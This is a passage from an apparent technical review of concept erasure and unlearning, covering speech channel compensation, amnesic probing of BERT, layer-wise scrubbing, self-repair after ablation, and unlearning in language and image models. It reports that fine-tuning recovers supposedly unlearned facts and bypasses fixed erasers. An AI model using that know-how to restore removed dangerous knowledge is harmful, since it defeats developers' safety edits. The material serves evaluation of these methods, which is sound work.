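The table of nurses and surgeons also describes speakers and phones if the coordinate measures pitch, high-voiced speakers replace nurses, low-voiced speakers replace surgeons, mobile calls replace women and desk-phone calls replace men. At first, the phone has no effect on this coordinate. After an eraser subtracts each phone's average, a high-voiced speaker is at 0.4 on the mobile and 1.6 on the desk phone, so the removal has created a channel effect. NAP would leave the coordinate unchanged because it doesn't vary between calls from the same speaker. TC-LEACE applies much the same principle to labelled concepts.

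If some speakers have used only one phone, any method that removes the channel completely must also remove speaker information. Suppose that half the calls are from desk phones and half from mobiles, and that on each type of phone a share *s* of the calls comes from people who never use the other. Everyone else uses both equally. A system that identifies the speaker from a channel-free vector has to give each name equally often on both types of phone. It is wrong whenever it names a desk-only speaker on a mobile call, and if it avoids those names, it is wrong on the desk-only speakers' own calls. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − *s*/2, which is 90% if *s* is 20% and 50% if nobody uses both types. To reach this limit, the vectors have to make each desk-only speaker identical to some mobile-only speaker.

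The limit applies to the speakers in the data. New speakers may have no such link between voice and phone, but an eraser fitted to the old speakers removes the same information from the new speakers' vectors. Switchboard had this link. Aronowitz's projection slightly harmed the matched Mixer back end, which is consistent with a small loss of this kind. The problem doesn't arise when every voice occurs on several channels, as in the RATS data.

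## Erasure inside a working model and in its weights, 2020 to 2026

A speaker vector is usually the last thing a network computes before a score. A language model, by contrast, keeps computing after researchers apply an eraser to a middle layer. Later layers can recompute the concept from whatever information the eraser left, and the input text still contains evidence of it. Anyone who has the weights can also train them further.

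Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each word or piece of a word. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Its attention heads bring information from other words into each vector, and its feed-forward part applies a nonlinear function to each vector separately.

A single layer can undo a linear erasure. Suppose a vector has three numbers. The first two, *a* and *b*, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the third is the concept, their product *c* = *ab*, stored by an earlier layer. LEACE deletes the third number. The first two average 0 whether *c* is 1 or −1, so no linear probe can find the concept. But *c* also equals |*a* + *b*| − 1, which the next layer can compute with two ordinary units, one for the positive part of *a* + *b* and one for the negative part. A linear probe after that layer can then recover *c* perfectly.

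### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which properties of a word BERT relies on. If BERT uses a word's part of speech to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse. They removed each property with INLP, let the rest of the model run, and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Since any change to the vectors can cause errors, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

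The table shows results for the hidden words that BERT learns to predict in training. The removal took place after the last layer, just before the prediction.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right, no removal | Words right, random directions | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
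| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name | 90.7% | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 2, so BERT appears to use parts of speech. A probe could identify the start of a phrase about as accurately as it could identify parts of speech, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than a point. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the model uses.

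The first row shows why the control is needed. INLP removed 820 directions, but a BERT vector has only 768 numbers, so nothing was left and the drop isn't evidence about grammar. With 45 parts of speech, removing random directions alone accounts for 32 of the 51 points lost.

BERT made the kind of errors expected. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a", after the removal.

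As a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether INLP had removed too much by giving the model the true part of speech and retraining the prediction step. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, which they took as a sign that little else was missing. But BERT never had the true part of speech of a hidden word, so supplying it could also have made up for other damage.

They then removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while removal from subsequent layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the word was hidden, removal from the second layer left later probes with 33% to 42% accuracy, little better than the 32% from always guessing the most common part of speech. Later layers can probably recover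 the part of speech of a visible word because the word itself largely determines it.

*LEACE* repeated the single-layer experiment on visible words and reports that INLP did the most damage at layer 6 of 12, while the paper's own eraser did the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the most damage at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random directions, so the peak at layer 6 may reflect general damage to the vectors.

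### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, an obvious remedy is to erase it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. Each erasure changes the vectors that later layers produce, so one can't fit all the erasers on the unaltered model. The procedure instead fits an eraser for the first layer, applies it, passes the erased vectors to the next layer, and fits the next eraser to the result.

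The test erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models. The table gives the average number of bits each model needed to encode one byte of new text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. SAL is an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column shows the result of predicting from overall frequencies alone, without context.

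| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
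| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* treats this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. The reliance is probably real, but the figures overstate it. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech could still use frequencies, so scrubbing must have disrupted other things too. The random control deletes the same number of directions but doesn't match the size of the change, which is probably much smaller in the control.

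At the first layer, LEACE and SAL leave the same information, so the gap between them shows how much LEACE's smaller edit helps when the rest of the model stays fixed.

Scrubbing also can't stop a model from using a concept within a layer. In the example with *a* and *b*, a layer could compute *c* and use it before the next eraser removed it.

### Compensation after ablation

To study how language models work, researchers often ablate a component, for example by replacing its output with what it produces on unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the predicted word. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and late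 feed-forward layers that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation when they removed single attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of it came from normalization, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks that vector, so dividing by the smaller size amplifies everything else.

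The compensation can come from a later component that stops counteracting the ablated one. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron, responding to the first, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If we ablate the first neuron, the later one no longer subtracts anything, and the total falls to 0. The loss is 3 instead of 5, which looks like a repair of 40% even though no backup has switched on.

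*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this explanation by gradually weakening the main signal. A backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later directions responded almost linearly, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. The result covers only one task and directions chosen for their links to words about truth, so other tasks may still involve real backups. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also supports a standing effect, because it finds that layers correct one another without any ablation.

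Either explanation makes a harmless removal weaker evidence that the model did not use the concept. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that some components look irrelevant until the main ones are removed, so it measures each component's importance again after removing others.

These experiments measured the model's output, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the missing information also returns. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues showed that it can in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026). Their model reads images and brightness measurements of galaxies. After its first layer, a linear probe explained 90.3% of the variation in how spread out a galaxy's light was. LEACE reduced this to zero. Right after the attention step of the second layer, a new linear probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unaltered model.

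Zhang and colleagues don't show how the information returned. The model keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, and they had verified the erasure only on the average of these vectors, so the second layer may have measured the spread again by comparing patches. The erasure still weakened a probe at the end of the model that predicted redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance. The probe explained 86.5% of the variation instead of 91.8%, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered the figure by only about 1 point.

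Erasing a concept at a later layer leaves fewer layers to rebuild it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased a term that measures interference between merged models, which isn't a concept in the usual sense. When the term was erased at depths 3 and 8, it returned to 99% to 100% of its original size by the end of the network, compared with 84% when it was erased at depth 20. However, the layers before a late erasure have already used whatever it removes.

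### Unlearning facts

A model supplies some knowledge, such as the year of an event, from its weights rather than from the input. Developers may want to remove this knowledge if it is private or dangerous. Methods for doing so, known as unlearning, usually train the model further until it stops giving the answers.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) propose a strict definition of successful unlearning. They use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. This is nonlinear guardedness applied to the weights instead of the vector.

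To test for hidden knowledge, they unlearned a set of unrelated facts, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing some of the facts shouldn't help anyone guess the others, so any recovered answers must have been in the weights already. They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts it had learned in its original training. Fine-tuning brought accuracy on the remaining facts back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

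The 88% recovery rate doesn't account for guessing. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, an 88% recovery would be a score of 61.6%. That score retains about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been there.

Two of the methods seemed to work on invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that this recent learning is superficial and easy to reverse. Tests on newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

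They also set up a case where they knew the facts were still present. They taught birthdays to the first half of the layers, froze that half, and trained only the second half to stop giving the answers. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. Fine-tuning also overcame RepNoise, a method designed to withstand it, after they searched widely for suitable training settings.

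Deeb and Roger's test resembles the semi-informed attack on voice anonymization, but it fine-tunes the model instead of retraining the verifier. In both cases, an attack may fail only because it is weak. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss facts that a method had hidden separately, each in its own part of the model. Fine-tuning also changes the model that contains the information, whereas the speech attacker can't alter the recordings.

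Fine-tuning can also get around an eraser that stays in place. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) found that a frozen LEACE layer did not measurably slow an image model in relearning the erased distinction.

### Damage to related concepts

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly, so unlearning more forcefully isn't a simple solution. Erased concepts were also recoverable in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), where image generators edited with nine different erasure methods could still reproduce images of them.

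In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) trace this conflict to overlap between concepts. They recorded a generator's internal vectors for many prompts about horses and took the region around these vectors to represent the concept. The overlap κ is the share of this region that other concepts also occupy. It was about 0.81 for horses, which overlap with donkeys and foals, and 0.27 for castles.

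Let ε be the highest chance that the edited model still draws the target for any prompt, γ the average distance by which the edit moves the vectors for other concepts, and *L* a limit on how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as the vectors move. Wang and colleagues prove that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/*L*.

With the same *L*, complete erasure of horses must therefore disturb other concepts at least three times as much as the minimum for castles. The proof assumes that the edit must move every vector in the horse region, including those from prompts about donkeys. The limit might not apply to an eraser that could use information elsewhere in the network to distinguish horse prompts from donkey prompts.

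The measurements don't depend on that assumption. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often a classifier recognised various concepts in the images. Indirect prompts mention only a concept's typical surroundings, such as a jockey at a racetrack. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over five concepts.

| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Related concepts kept, relative to the original |
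|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

No method scored above 90% in the first column and above 80% in the last. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%. But SLD beat STEREO on both indirect prompts and related concepts, so some of the damage comes from the method rather than the overlap.

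The link with overlap was clearest for STEREO, which kept 32% of related concepts after erasing castles and 2% after erasing dogs, the concept with the greatest overlap. Across five further concepts and four methods, the average fell from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap increased, a small effect but consistent with the theory. The same problem arises in speech when two speakers differ only along a direction that NAP deletes, as speakers A and C did.

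### Leaving the material out of training

A model that has never seen a fact meets Deeb and Roger's definition, as long as the rest of its training text doesn't give the answer away. For example, when they fine-tuned a model on some invented birthdays without ever teaching it the others, it never scored above 31.2% on the others, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Filtering the training data is therefore a more direct way to keep knowledge out of a model than trying to hide it afterwards. But Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter a large model's data and retrain the model. Developers also have to know in advance what to leave out, and filtering doesn't stop someone from teaching the model the same facts later.

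A less drastic option is to make a feature harder to learn. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE does this reliably. Quadratic erasers, which remove more than differences in averages, sometimes made the feature easier to learn.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. If the teacher never learned the unwanted material, the student can't learn it from the teacher's answers, but a student that starts from the old weights may still contain it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested this with text that a model had memorised. Imitating a teacher that had never memorised the text stopped the model from reciting it, with almost no loss of its other abilities, but a probe for memorised text was still 92.2% accurate.

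That accuracy doesn't prove the memory survived. In a related test on the small model Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy's probes reached 92.9% in one of 20 trials with shuffled labels. Even an untrained network, which can't have memorised anything, showed more than half of the trained network's average signal.

Channel compensation has no close counterpart to filtering training data, because every voice recording passes through some channel. Engineers could record all their training speech with one microphone, but the network would then have no examples of how other microphones change a voice. Data augmentation does the opposite by adding as many kinds of distortion as possible.
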